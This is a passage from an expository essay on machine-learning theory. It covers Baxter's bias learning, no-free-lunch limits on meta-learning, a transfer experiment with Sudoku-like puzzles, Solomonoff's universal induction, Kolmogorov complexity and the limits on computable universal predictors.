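and that n and m are both at least 64/ε². C₁ is the effective size of the family, counting classes as the same if they do about equally well on the tasks. C₂ is the effective number of ways to choose n functions, one per task, from a common class. The n in the denominator of the second condition makes it possible for tasks to share the cost of learning. If ln C₂ grows in proportion to n, this cancels out and nothing is saved. If it doesn't grow at all, each task needs only 1/n as many examples.

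The saving is easier to see in a small finite case. Suppose each input has 1,000 yes-or-no features, and every task depends on the same three of them, though the learner doesn't know which. There are 166,167,000 ways to choose three features and 256 yes-or-no functions of the three. A learner facing one task has to pay for both choices, but a learner facing n tasks pays for the choice of features only once. The counting argument behind the bound for ordinary learning then gives these figures, for an average error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence:

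| Tasks learned together | Examples per task that suffice |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 275 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 100 | 58 |

Once the learner has the right three features, 86 examples are enough for a single new task, against 275 without them. (This is more than 58 because the guarantee for a hundred tasks covers only their average error.)

Baxter derives the same pattern for neural networks in which all tasks share k features but combine them differently. If the shared part has W adjustable weights and n tasks are learned together, the number of examples needed per task is proportional to k + W/n. A new task then needs a number proportional to k. He also proves a nearly matching lower bound for networks with yes-or-no outputs, so the saving isn't an artefact of a loose analysis.

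The bound on the number of tasks is much too pessimistic. With ε = 0.1, the general theorem requires at least 6,400 tasks, and for neural networks the requirement grows in proportion to W, the number of parameters in the features. In an experiment Baxter ran with Peter Bartlett, the features had several hundred thousand parameters, yet training them on 400 Japanese characters made them good enough to classify some 2,600 others.

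### A distribution over tasks is a domain one level up

Baxter's model has the same structure as ordinary learning, with everything moved up a level:

| Ordinary learning | Bias learning |
| --- | --- |
| Examples come from a fixed distribution P | Tasks come from a fixed distribution Q |
| The learner chooses a function from a class H | The learner chooses a class H from a family |
| The result works for new examples from P | The result works for new tasks from Q |
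| The choice of H is the bias | The choice of family is the "hyper-bias" |

Baxter calls the choice of family "hyper-bias", and he raises the worry that it only replaces one hard choice with another. He answers that the second choice is often much easier. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter may still be confident that some small set of them does, and can then use a large neural network to search for it. That seems right, and it explains why the method is useful. But somebody still has to choose the family. If it contains only the class of all functions, for instance, the learner has no narrower class to find.

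Baxter also says that his guarantees depend on tasks coming from a probability distribution, Q. In effect, Q is a domain whose members are tasks, and the guarantees cover only new tasks from the same Q. Even for those tasks, the guarantees limit only the average error. An average error of 2% is compatible with a class that is perfect on 96% of tasks and no better than a coin toss on the other 4%.

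Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates what goes wrong when the distribution over tasks is unlike the world. He imagines an agent that learns to follow driving directions from simulated teachers, some of whom believe that parallel streets meet. The agent would benefit from working out each teacher's geometry, but doing so with real people would waste time. Learning from a wide range of teachers doesn't necessarily fix this, since the range may be unrealistic. If the teachers' beliefs about geometry changed with the day of the week, a good meta-learner would learn to take the day into account. Hansen concludes that general AI should train on tasks like those people face, which amounts to choosing Q by hand.

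One could add another level and learn the family from many environments. Baxter mentions work that extends his model to any number of levels. But each new level needs its own distribution and its own set of options.

### Why experience cannot be the first source of a bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that this regress has no natural end. Suppose a learner will face N problems, and the answer to each is a function from n inputs to k possible outputs. Even if the learner sees the entire function for each of the first m problems, without noise, k^((N−m)n) sequences of functions agree with what it has seen, and each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in equally many of them. The proof reduces this to the ordinary no-free-lunch theorem by numbering the functions from 0 to kⁿ − 1. The sequence of problems is then a function from a problem's position to the number of its answer, and the learner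 has seen only the first m values of that function.

Suppose each problem's answer is a function from 19 values to 19 values, and the first hundred answers were all straight lines. This record fits both "every answer is a straight line" and "the first hundred answers are straight lines and all later ones are cubics from H₂". If all sequences that begin this way count equally, the share in which the next answer is a line is 361 in 19¹⁹, or about one in 5 × 10²¹, the same as before the first problem.

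This doesn't contradict Baxter's theorem. Counting all sequences equally amounts to drawing each task independently from a Q that gives every function the same probability. The theorem still holds for that Q, but no small class does well on the training tasks, so the learner finds only that there is no useful bias to learn. A learner can succeed in Baxter's model because Q may give some functions a higher probability than others, and because Baxter assumes that future tasks come from the same Q as past ones, which rules out the switch to cubics.

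Evolution may seem to show that a learner can acquire its bias from experience, since it produced capable learners from ancestors that presumably knew nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea on a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature's genes fix a function from 19 values to 19 values. Each day brings one input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor's function returns the right value for those three. The question is how many of them survive the fourth day, when a new input arrives.

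The survival rate on the fourth day depends on the initial population. If all functions were equally common, one survivor in 19 would live through the fourth day, the same rate as on the first. Selection removes creatures just as Bayes' theorem removes hypotheses, so the initial population acts as the prior. If the population matched the earlier Bayesian's prior, with half the weight on straight lines, about 95% would survive the fourth day. Adding mutation wouldn't change the conclusion, because some process would have to make useful mutations more common than they would be in a uniform mixture.

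Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution began with a favourable mixture of functions. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, and may have done so even before life began, so functions that small circuits can compute would have appeared more often than others. On this account, selection refined a bias that came from physics and chemistry.

Experience can't be the first source of a bias, but it can turn a very weak initial bias into a strong one. Suppose a learner assigns a probability of one in 10¹⁸ to the hypothesis that every function it has to learn is a straight line chosen at random, and otherwise treats all functions alike. If it sees one complete function and it is a line, the odds that all of them are lines rise to about 5,500 to 1 in favour. The initial preference would be too small to notice in practice, but without it, even a hundred lines in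 a row would teach the learner nothing about the next function.

### An experiment with held-out rules

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, used puzzles similar to Sudoku to measure how far learned bias transfers in practice. Each world is a set of 6 × 6 grids in which every row and column contains each of the symbols 1 to 6 once. The grids in a world must also satisfy two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule requires every value in row 6 to equal the value in the same column of row 1 plus 3, going back to 1 after 6. A puzzle is a grid with some cells blank and exactly one valid completion.

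They trained small neural networks, with just over a million parameters, on 2,000 puzzles from each of 500 worlds. Some networks received a symbolic description of the added rules with every puzzle. Others received two solved grids from the same world and had to infer the rules from those. A third group received no information about the rules beyond the puzzle itself. The tests had four levels of novelty:

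- a new puzzle from a world in the training set
- a new combination of familiar rules
- a world that mixes two groups of rules that never occurred together in training
- a world with a rule that never occurred in training, although its parts did

For the last level, the held-out rules linked pairs of columns. In the "unsupported" condition, no training world contained a rule linking two columns, though some linked two rows. In the "supported" condition, 228 training worlds contained other links between columns. This is the percentage of puzzles that each kind of network completed without a single wrong cell, averaged over four training runs:

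| Test | No information | Description | Two solved grids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| New combination | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| New pairing of rule groups | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| New rule, unsupported | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| New rule, supported | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

New combinations barely reduced accuracy. Baxter's theory covers this case, since those worlds are in effect further draws from the same Q. His guarantee doesn't extend to the last three rows, where results range from good to worse than having no description. On an unsupported rule, giving the network a correct description reduced accuracy by 17.5 points compared with giving it none. Gangloff and Hůla found the same effect in six further tests with other held-out rules, with losses of 9 to 17 points.

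Their explanation is that a network that always receives a description never learns to infer rules from the grid, so it has no other way to find the rule when it can't interpret the description. To test this, they removed the description from a random half of the training examples. Accuracy on unsupported rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, higher than that of the network with no information, while accuracy on new combinations fell by only about two percentage points. This supports the explanation, though they didn't examine what happens inside the networks.

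The kind of experience mattered more than the amount. In one set of tests on unsupported rules, doubling the number of training worlds while keeping the number of training steps the same raised accuracy with descriptions only from 36% to 43%, still below the 47% of a network given no information. By contrast, when 25 of the 500 training worlds mixed the two groups of rules, accuracy on new pairings rose from 67.6% to 89.2%. With 100 such worlds, it reached 96.6%.

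Gangloff and Hůla tested only small networks of a single design on one family of puzzles, not large language models. Whether descriptions or solved grids worked better on familiar rules also depended on the length of training. So the percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The more general finding is that networks could apply a new rule well when they had seen its parts together in other rules, but often couldn't when they had seen the parts only separately.

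### Does training on very many domains escape the regress?

Current AI systems learn from far more than 500 worlds. Developers *pretrain* a large model on text and other data from practically every field, then use it on problems they never planned for. The history of machine learning supports this approach. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that building in human ideas about how thinking works fails in the long run. In image recognition, for example, networks with a few general assumptions about images beat older systems based on hand-designed features. Networks with even fewer built-in assumptions have since largely replaced them.

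Formally, though, pretraining only widens the domain, and a guarantee for new draws from a wide mixture of data doesn't cover problems outside that mixture. The meta-learning version of no free lunch still applies, however large the mixture is. The network's design and training procedure also give it a bias before training begins.

The practical gain can still be very large. With a wider mixture of training problems, a new problem is more likely to resemble one of them, and a single model is more likely to do well on both. The supported rules also show that a learner can succeed outside its training distribution when the new problem combines parts in familiar ways. But nobody can check in advance that an unspecified problem will resemble the training problems in either way. That depends on the world, and even if the problem does, the learner can exploit the resemblance only if its initial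 bias allows it.

Since a learner can start with a very weak bias and acquire the rest from experience, its initial bias need not be tailored to any field. It only has to give some weight to every regularity the learner might need to discover. Ebtekar and colleagues defend universal induction, which gives more weight to shorter programs, as a candidate for this initial bias.

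## What is universal induction, and what does it guarantee?

Universal induction is a method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to the patterns with shorter programs. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated induction as the problem of continuing a very long sequence of symbols. He based a sequence's prior probability on how long an input a universal Turing machine needs to print it. By his own account, the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied much of the missing rigour in his dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (1971).

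### From a list of rules to a weighted vote

Suppose a learner has to guess each bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. It knows that the sequence follows one of a million rules on a numbered list, but not which one. One strategy is to guess using the first rule on the list that fits the bits so far. Each wrong guess eliminates at least one rule, so the learner could make as many as 999,999 errors before reaching the right one. Hutter compares this with taking a majority vote among the rules that still fit. With the vote, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most 19 errors.

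If the list is infinite, the rules can't all have the same positive weight, but the learner can choose positive weights that add up to at most 1. It then guesses the bit predicted by the rules with more total weight. Each wrong guess eliminates rules with at least half of the remaining weight, but never the right rule. If the right rule has weight w, the learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. Hutter suggests giving rule number i a weight of 1/(i + 1)², which limits the learner to 39 errors if the millionth rule is right.

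### Log loss, mixtures and regret

Real data are often noisy, so it helps to replace rules with *predictors*, which assign a probability to each possible next bit. If a predictor assigned probability p to the bit that came next, its *log loss* on that bit is −log₂ p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.15 bits for 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. The losses on a sequence x add up to −log₂ ν(x), where ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that the predictor ν assigned to the successive bits of x.

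Now take any list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on, finite or infinite, with positive weights wᵢ that add up to at most 1. Their *mixture* is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

Given x, the mixture assigns probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian prediction with the weights as the prior.

*Regret* is how much more loss a predictor suffers than a chosen competitor on the same data. The regret of the mixture against any νᵢ is at most log₂(1/wᵢ), however long the sequence is. To prove this, note that wᵢνᵢ(x) is one term of the sum and no term is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

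−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

For example, suppose predictor A always gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, B always gives 0.5 and C always gives 0.1. Their initial weights in the mixture are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the first eight bits are all 1s, A's total loss is 1.22 bits and the mixture's is 3.19 bits. The regret is therefore 1.97 bits, just under the limit of log₂ 4 = 2. By then A has 98% of the weight, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 1.

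Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the bound holds for every sequence, even one an adversary chooses. It doesn't require a probability distribution over the data or an average over targets. But it only compares the mixture with the predictors on the list, so if they all do badly, the mixture can too.

### A weight for every program

Solomonoff put every program on the list. The natural weight for a program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin ℓ times. But if every string of bits counts as a program, these weights add up to infinity, because there are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ and so each length contributes a total weight of 1.

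The solution is to require that no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 satisfy this condition, and their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Bédard (2025) proves in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the total for such a set never exceeds 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. Each string corresponds to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. The string 10, for instance, corresponds to the numbers from 1/2 up to 3/4. A string of length ℓ covers an interval of length 2^(−ℓ), and two intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other. The intervals for a permitted set of programs therefore don't overlap, and because they all lie between 0 and 1, their total length is at most 1.

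The universal machine in this construction reads its input from left to right and can't erase what it has printed. Solomonoff's prior gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, possibly followed by more bits. To avoid counting a program twice, p must end at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x. M(x) is thus the probability that a universal machine with coin tosses for input prints something that begins with x.

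Suppose the data so far are "01" repeated fifty times. On some reference machine, a program that prints "01" forever might take 30 bits, and one that prints "01" fifty times and then only 1s might take 40. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so between these two the mixture strongly favours 0 as the next bit. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and of the two only the longer one still contributes to predictions.

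Programs can also describe noisy sources. A program can keep reading coin tosses after its own code and use them to output a 1, say, nine times out of ten, which makes it equivalent to predictor A.

Some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything else, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 coming next can add up to less than one. The halting problem means that no procedure can identify and remove all these programs. Levin therefore extended the class of predictors to include those whose probabilities add up to less than one. A program can list all the members of this larger class, and their mixture is also a member. Solomonoff preferred to rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

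### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x on the reference machine and then stops. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print 1 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. As the earlier count of short descriptions suggests, fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

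Three people arrived at this measure independently. According to Bédard, Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Gregory Chaitin in randomness. The measure is closely related to Solomonoff's prior, because the shortest program that prints x contributes the largest term to M(x). For most purposes, −log₂ M(x) and K(x) are nearly equal.

Program lengths depend on the machine, as anyone who has rewritten a program in another language knows. The *invariance theorem*, which Levin credits to Kolmogorov and independently to Solomonoff, limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

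K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

This holds because U is universal, so it can run an interpreter for V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x makes a program for U that prints x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. By a similar argument, M changes by at most a constant factor between machines.

If the interpreter takes 5,000 bits, changing machines makes little difference to a string's complexity when that complexity is a million bits, but it can completely change the ranking of strings with complexities of a few hundred bits. Hutter (2010), in *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the choice of machine is a serious obstacle on small problems.

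### How much is the regret bound worth?

A competitor with a program of ℓ bits has a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ) in the mixture, so the regret against it is at most ℓ bits. Against a competitor whose program is 100 bits long, total regret is at most about 100 bits, however long the data are:

| Symbols predicted | Upper limit on average regret, in bits per symbol |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |
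| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |

The guarantee is useless after 100 symbols, because a predictor that always assigns 50% probability also loses only 1 bit per symbol, but after a million symbols the mixture is practically as good as the competitor.

If the 100-bit program prints the sequence exactly, its own loss is zero, so the bound limits the mixture's total loss to about 100 bits. Each time the mixture guesses wrong, it has given the right bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least 1 bit to its loss. It can therefore make at most about 100 wrong guesses, even over an infinite sequence.

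The bound doesn't determine when those mistakes will happen, so a long run of correct predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will be correct. Suppose the data are a million 0s followed by 1s forever. If "print 0s forever" takes 20 bits and the true program takes 45, then just before the change the wrong program has about 34 million times the weight of the right one. The mixture therefore gives the next bit a probability of almost 1 of being 0, and the first 1 adds about 25 bits to its loss. Its predictions then recover immediately, and its total loss stays within 45 bits.

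The guarantee's usefulness also depends heavily on the competitor's length. If a program could imitate a particular human expert, it would be in the mixture too, and the regret against it would be bounded. But if that program took a trillion bits, the guarantee might not be useful until the mixture had processed trillions of symbols. Much of the expert's advantage would come from knowledge the mixture doesn't start with.

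### Convergence to the true probabilities

So far the data could be anything. Solomonoff also proved a stronger result for data from a source whose probabilities a program can calculate. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, states it in this form. Let μ be the source, and let dₜ be the difference between the probability that μ gives to the t-th bit being 1 and the probability that the rescaled universal mixture gives to it. Then the expected total of the squared differences satisfies

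E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2, approximately,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for calculating μ's probabilities. (Hutter's version has twice this limit because he adds the errors for both possible bits.)

This bound follows from the regret bound. The mixture includes the source, so its total expected regret against the source is at most about K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 nats. On each bit, the expected regret in nats is at least twice the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the source's. The expected sum of these squared differences is therefore at most about K(μ) ln 2 / 2.

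For a source with a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35. On average, the mixture's probability is therefore off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 bits, out of infinitely many. Over a million bits, the root mean square error is at most about 0.006.

The source may change its behaviour over time, and each bit may depend on the whole history, provided that a single program describes how the source behaves. Learning theory's usual guarantees, by contrast, assume independent examples from a fixed distribution. Two different sources may eventually give the same probabilities, so the learner may be unable to tell which one it faces, but its predictions still converge to the true probabilities. Hutter says that for most sources, no other choice of weights would give a significantly better bound.

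Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. In one of Hutter's examples, someone chooses between sunglasses and an umbrella. Sunglasses cost 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain, while an umbrella costs 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain. The best choice is sunglasses if the probability of rain is below 1/8, and an umbrella otherwise. For any decision problem of this kind, with losses between 0 and 1, Hutter proves that

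√(loss using M) − √(loss using μ) ≤ √(2K(μ) ln 2 + a constant).

Suppose K(μ) is 100 and we ignore the constant. If a person who knows the true probabilities has an expected total loss of 10,000, then someone who relies on M has an expected loss of at most about 12,500. If the informed person's expected loss is a million, the other person's is at most 2.4% higher. This assumes that the decisions don't affect what happens next. Hutter's agent AIXI extends the theory to the case where they do.

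### Why the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule this out

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) replaces the uniform average behind the no-free-lunch theorems with Solomonoff's prior. Under this prior, fair coin tosses determine a program, and a universal machine runs it to produce the data. If the tosses determined the data directly, every sequence of a given length would be equally probable. Because they determine a program instead, sequences with short programs are much more probable than the rest.

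The theorems still apply to the universal mixture, but its bias adds little to its loss when the bias is wrong. A predictor that always assigns 50% to the next bit has a program perhaps 20 bits long, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds that predictor's by more than about 20 bits, even on pure noise. On sequences with short descriptions, the mixture's advantage over that predictor grows without limit.

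Lattimore and Hutter prove that a free lunch exists under this prior, in a setting where a learner sees the labels of some inputs and must label the others without feedback. The inputs are strings of n bits, the labels are 0 or 1, and the learner has seen all but k of the labels. For any fixed k and large enough n, some learner has an expected error below 1/2. They prove this using a learner that answers 1 if every label it has seen is 1. The function that always gives 1 has a short program, so its prior probability stays above a fixed level as n grows. The functions that agree with it on every seen input but differ on some unseen input become less and less probable.

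They call this result "extremely weak", which is fair, since the learner sees nearly all the labels and its advantage may be tiny. A second theorem is more useful. It concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen, where a function is simple if a short program can calculate the labels from the inputs. If the inputs are easy to describe and the learner sees a small random fraction of their labels, m in all, then its error on the rest is at most roughly

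2K / m,

where K is the complexity of the target function in bits.

If there are a million inputs, the learner sees 100,000 labels, and the target has a complexity of 500 bits, the limit is about 1%. The formula leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at around 100 to 500 bits each and which could roughly double the limit. The result resembles the bound for a finite hypothesis class, but the length of the target's description replaces ln|H|, and nobody has to choose a class in advance.

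The selection of training examples still matters. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen strings of four bits, with each string's first bit as its label. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong about all eight remaining strings. With a random selection, the learner would probably find the right rule. (With so few strings the result could also depend on the reference machine, so they recommend imagining the same example with more than a thousand.)

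The preference for simplicity has been described as a universal bias because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. Whether that is true depends on the reference machine, since a machine with a built-in command for cubics gives cubics shorter programs. The proofs do show that one fixed prior can have useful guarantees for every target with a short enough description.

### In what sense is this learning domain-independent?

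Solomonoff claimed in 1964 that almost all problems of induction, if not all, can be expressed as predicting a sequence. Text, images and measurements can be converted into bits. A learner that has to classify papayas could receive a sequence that gives each papaya's colour and softness, followed by its label.

Predicting the whole sequence would mean predicting the colours as well, which the task doesn't require. Hutter avoids this by putting the inputs on a separate tape, so the learner predicts only the labels. A program must write each label before it can read the next input. The guarantees then hold for any inputs, provided a computable distribution generates the labels from them. Solomonoff uses a similar construction for pairs of questions and answers. His examples include questions in ordinary language, descriptions of mushrooms with the answer "edible" or "poisonous", and numbers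 paired with noisy values of an unknown function.

Universal induction needs only a way to write the inputs as bits, not a domain in the technical sense. The guarantee still holds if the distribution of inputs changes from one week to the next. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, because in those theorems the learner receives no labels from the new domain. In universal induction, the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, so it can correct itself.

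Solomonoff considers a system that has answered many algebra questions with few errors and is suddenly given questions about linguistics. Nobody would expect it to keep doing so well. The theorem allows for this because a source that can answer both kinds of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions. If the description grows from 1,000 to 3,000 bits, the bound on the total expected squared error rises from about 690 to about 2,080, so the learner can make many new errors at the start of the new subject and stay within it.

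If the subjects have something in common, the increase is smaller. In the earlier example, each task has 1,000 yes-or-no features, but all the tasks depend on the same three. Specifying those three features takes about 27 bits, and specifying each task's function of them takes 8. A hundred separate descriptions would take about 3,530 bits, but one program that specifies the features once needs only about 830, plus some fixed code. The mixture contains that program, so it gets the benefit of meta-learning without a separate level for learning the bias. This works even if the input doesn't indicate that the tasks are related or where each one begins.

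Universal induction is domain-independent because the same prior and the same theorem cover every computable pattern. But domains with longer descriptions require more data, and the limit on the errors in each domain depends on how much of its structure the learner has already found in other domains.

### The assumption that remains

The convergence theorem assumes that the data come from a computable source. Hutter considers this assumption mild, since the class of computable distributions includes all currently accepted theories of physics. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an inductive assumption and is hard to assess, because nobody knows whether everything in nature is computable.

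The regret bound holds without that assumption about the data. It requires only that the competitors are computable, which is easier to accept because any method that people could turn into a program is computable. Sterkenburg compares this to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that we can't show that induction will succeed, but might be able to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. If the data had no computable structure, the mixture might predict badly, but no program would do much better.

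Assuming that data are computable guarantees little when the data are finite. Every finite sequence is computable, since a program can contain a copy of it. The regret bound relative to that program is slightly larger than the length of the data, so it guarantees nothing useful. A learner benefits only if some good predictor has a description much shorter than the data, and no theorem ensures that real data will have such a predictor. The guarantees also hold for the exact mixture, which no program can compute.

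## Can a universal learner be computed?

No program can offer the same guarantees as the uncomputable mixture, by an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find a formal method for weighing evidence. Sterkenburg restates the argument as a conflict between two demands on a predictor. It must learn every computable sequence, meaning that its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, and it must itself be computable.

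### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, because for any such predictor we can construct a computable sequence that it fails to learn. We construct the sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the bits so far. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the next bit is 0. Otherwise the next bit is 1. A program can follow this rule because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is computable too. The predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per symbol. A predictor that contains the rule has no loss, so the original predictor's regret grows without limit.

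Laplace's rule is a simple case. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. The recipe then starts like this:

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |

The result is 10 repeated forever. The pattern is simple enough for a child to continue, but Laplace's rule never predicts it better than a coin toss would. We could add a test for alternating bits, but the improved predictor would also be computable, so there would be another sequence that it predicts badly.

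The mixture of all computable predictors does learn every computable sequence. The argument doesn't apply to it because it isn't computable. To compute it, a program would need a list of all computable predictors, and any list that a program can produce either leaves some out or includes programs that can run forever without outputting a prediction.

### Approximation from below

Levin got around the problem by requiring something weaker than computability. A program can approximate Solomonoff's prior M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever one of length ℓ finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x) and never exceeds it. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called *semi-computable*. The approximation doesn't show how close the total is to M(x), because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print x.

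Another reason Levin's larger class can contain its own universal mixture is that it includes predictors whose probabilities add up to less than one. Sterkenburg explains this by analogy with programs that turn one number into another. Suppose a program could list exactly the programs that always give an answer. Then "run program number i on the number i and add 1" would also always give an answer, but it would differ from every program on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list also includes programs that may run forever, the contradiction disappears, because the new program can be on the list and never finish when run on its own number.

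The probability that the next bit is 1, however, is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and its estimate can rise or fall even while the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both rise. Suppose the programs that have finished so far contribute 4/1024 to M(x) and 3/1024 to M(x1), so the estimated probability of a 1 is 75%. If a 7-bit program then finishes printing x and continues with a 0, it adds 8/1024 to M(x) alone, and the estimate falls to 25%. If a 6-bit program later does the same but continues with a 1, it adds 16/1024 to both, and the estimate rises to 68%.

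Such a quantity is *limit-computable*. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is better than the previous one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that the predictions are limit-computable but not semi-computable. Solomonoff's rescaling of the two probabilities doesn't make the predictions easier to compute.

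Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not semi-computable. If they were, a program could eventually confirm any case where the probability of a 1 exceeded 1/2, because its rising estimates would pass 1/2. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the program confirms that the next bit has a probability above 1/2 of being 1, writing a 0 instead, and repeating the process. The confirmation always comes, because otherwise the sequence would continue with 1s forever, which would make it computable, and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is also computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2. It therefore fails to learn the sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

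Limit-computable predictors are hard to accept as legitimate methods. Sterkenburg points out that a person who has to bet on the next bit must stop the approximation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, nobody can follow the method. Looking for a predictor that is universal among limit-computable ones doesn't help either, because the diagonal argument works again at that level.

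Ebtekar and colleagues accept that universal induction isn't a practical algorithm, but defend it as the formal optimum for a learner with unlimited computing power. Sterkenburg objects that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another. Both points seem right. Any computable rival can outperform the ideal only by a limited amount, but the ideal doesn't rank the programs people can run.

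### Powerful predictors are complicated

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but an elegant one might learn all the reasonably simple ones. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) investigates this possibility for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data. To succeed on a sequence, they only need to stop making mistakes eventually.

A simple predictor can succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 succeeds on any sequence of a billion random bits followed only by 0s. But it can't succeed on all complex sequences. If a predictor has a 500-bit program, a program for its diagonal sequence needs only those 500 bits and perhaps 50 more to reverse each prediction. The predictor therefore fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 550 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence with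 a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

Legg also shows how to build a predictor of about that size. It stores one large number, h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit using the first one that matches the data. Programs that print only finitely many bits eventually drop out, and after enough data, the remaining programs that match it all continue in the same way. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, a short predictor could calculate h instead of storing it and be just as powerful, which Legg's lower limit rules out.

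Beyond some value of n, it is also impossible to prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose such proofs existed for arbitrarily large n. One could then write a program that searches all possible proofs in order until it finds one for some predictor, and prints that predictor. The program would consist of some fixed code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor whose complexity must be at least about n, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of proof system and reference machine. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

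This conclusion depends on requiring the learner to predict every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After n bits of data, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and follows the first whose output matches the data. Any program that prints a sequence requiring a complicated predictor must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps to print the first n bits, for infinitely many n. At n = 300, that is already more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to see why a learner would need to predict such sequences.

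The short predictor is too slow to use, however. After 30 bits it may have to run for 2⁶² steps, which would take 146 years at a billion steps per second. A faster predictor still fails on the sequence that reverses each of its predictions, and that sequence can be computed almost as fast as the predictor runs. Any realistic theory therefore has to account for running time as well as program length.

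### Levin search

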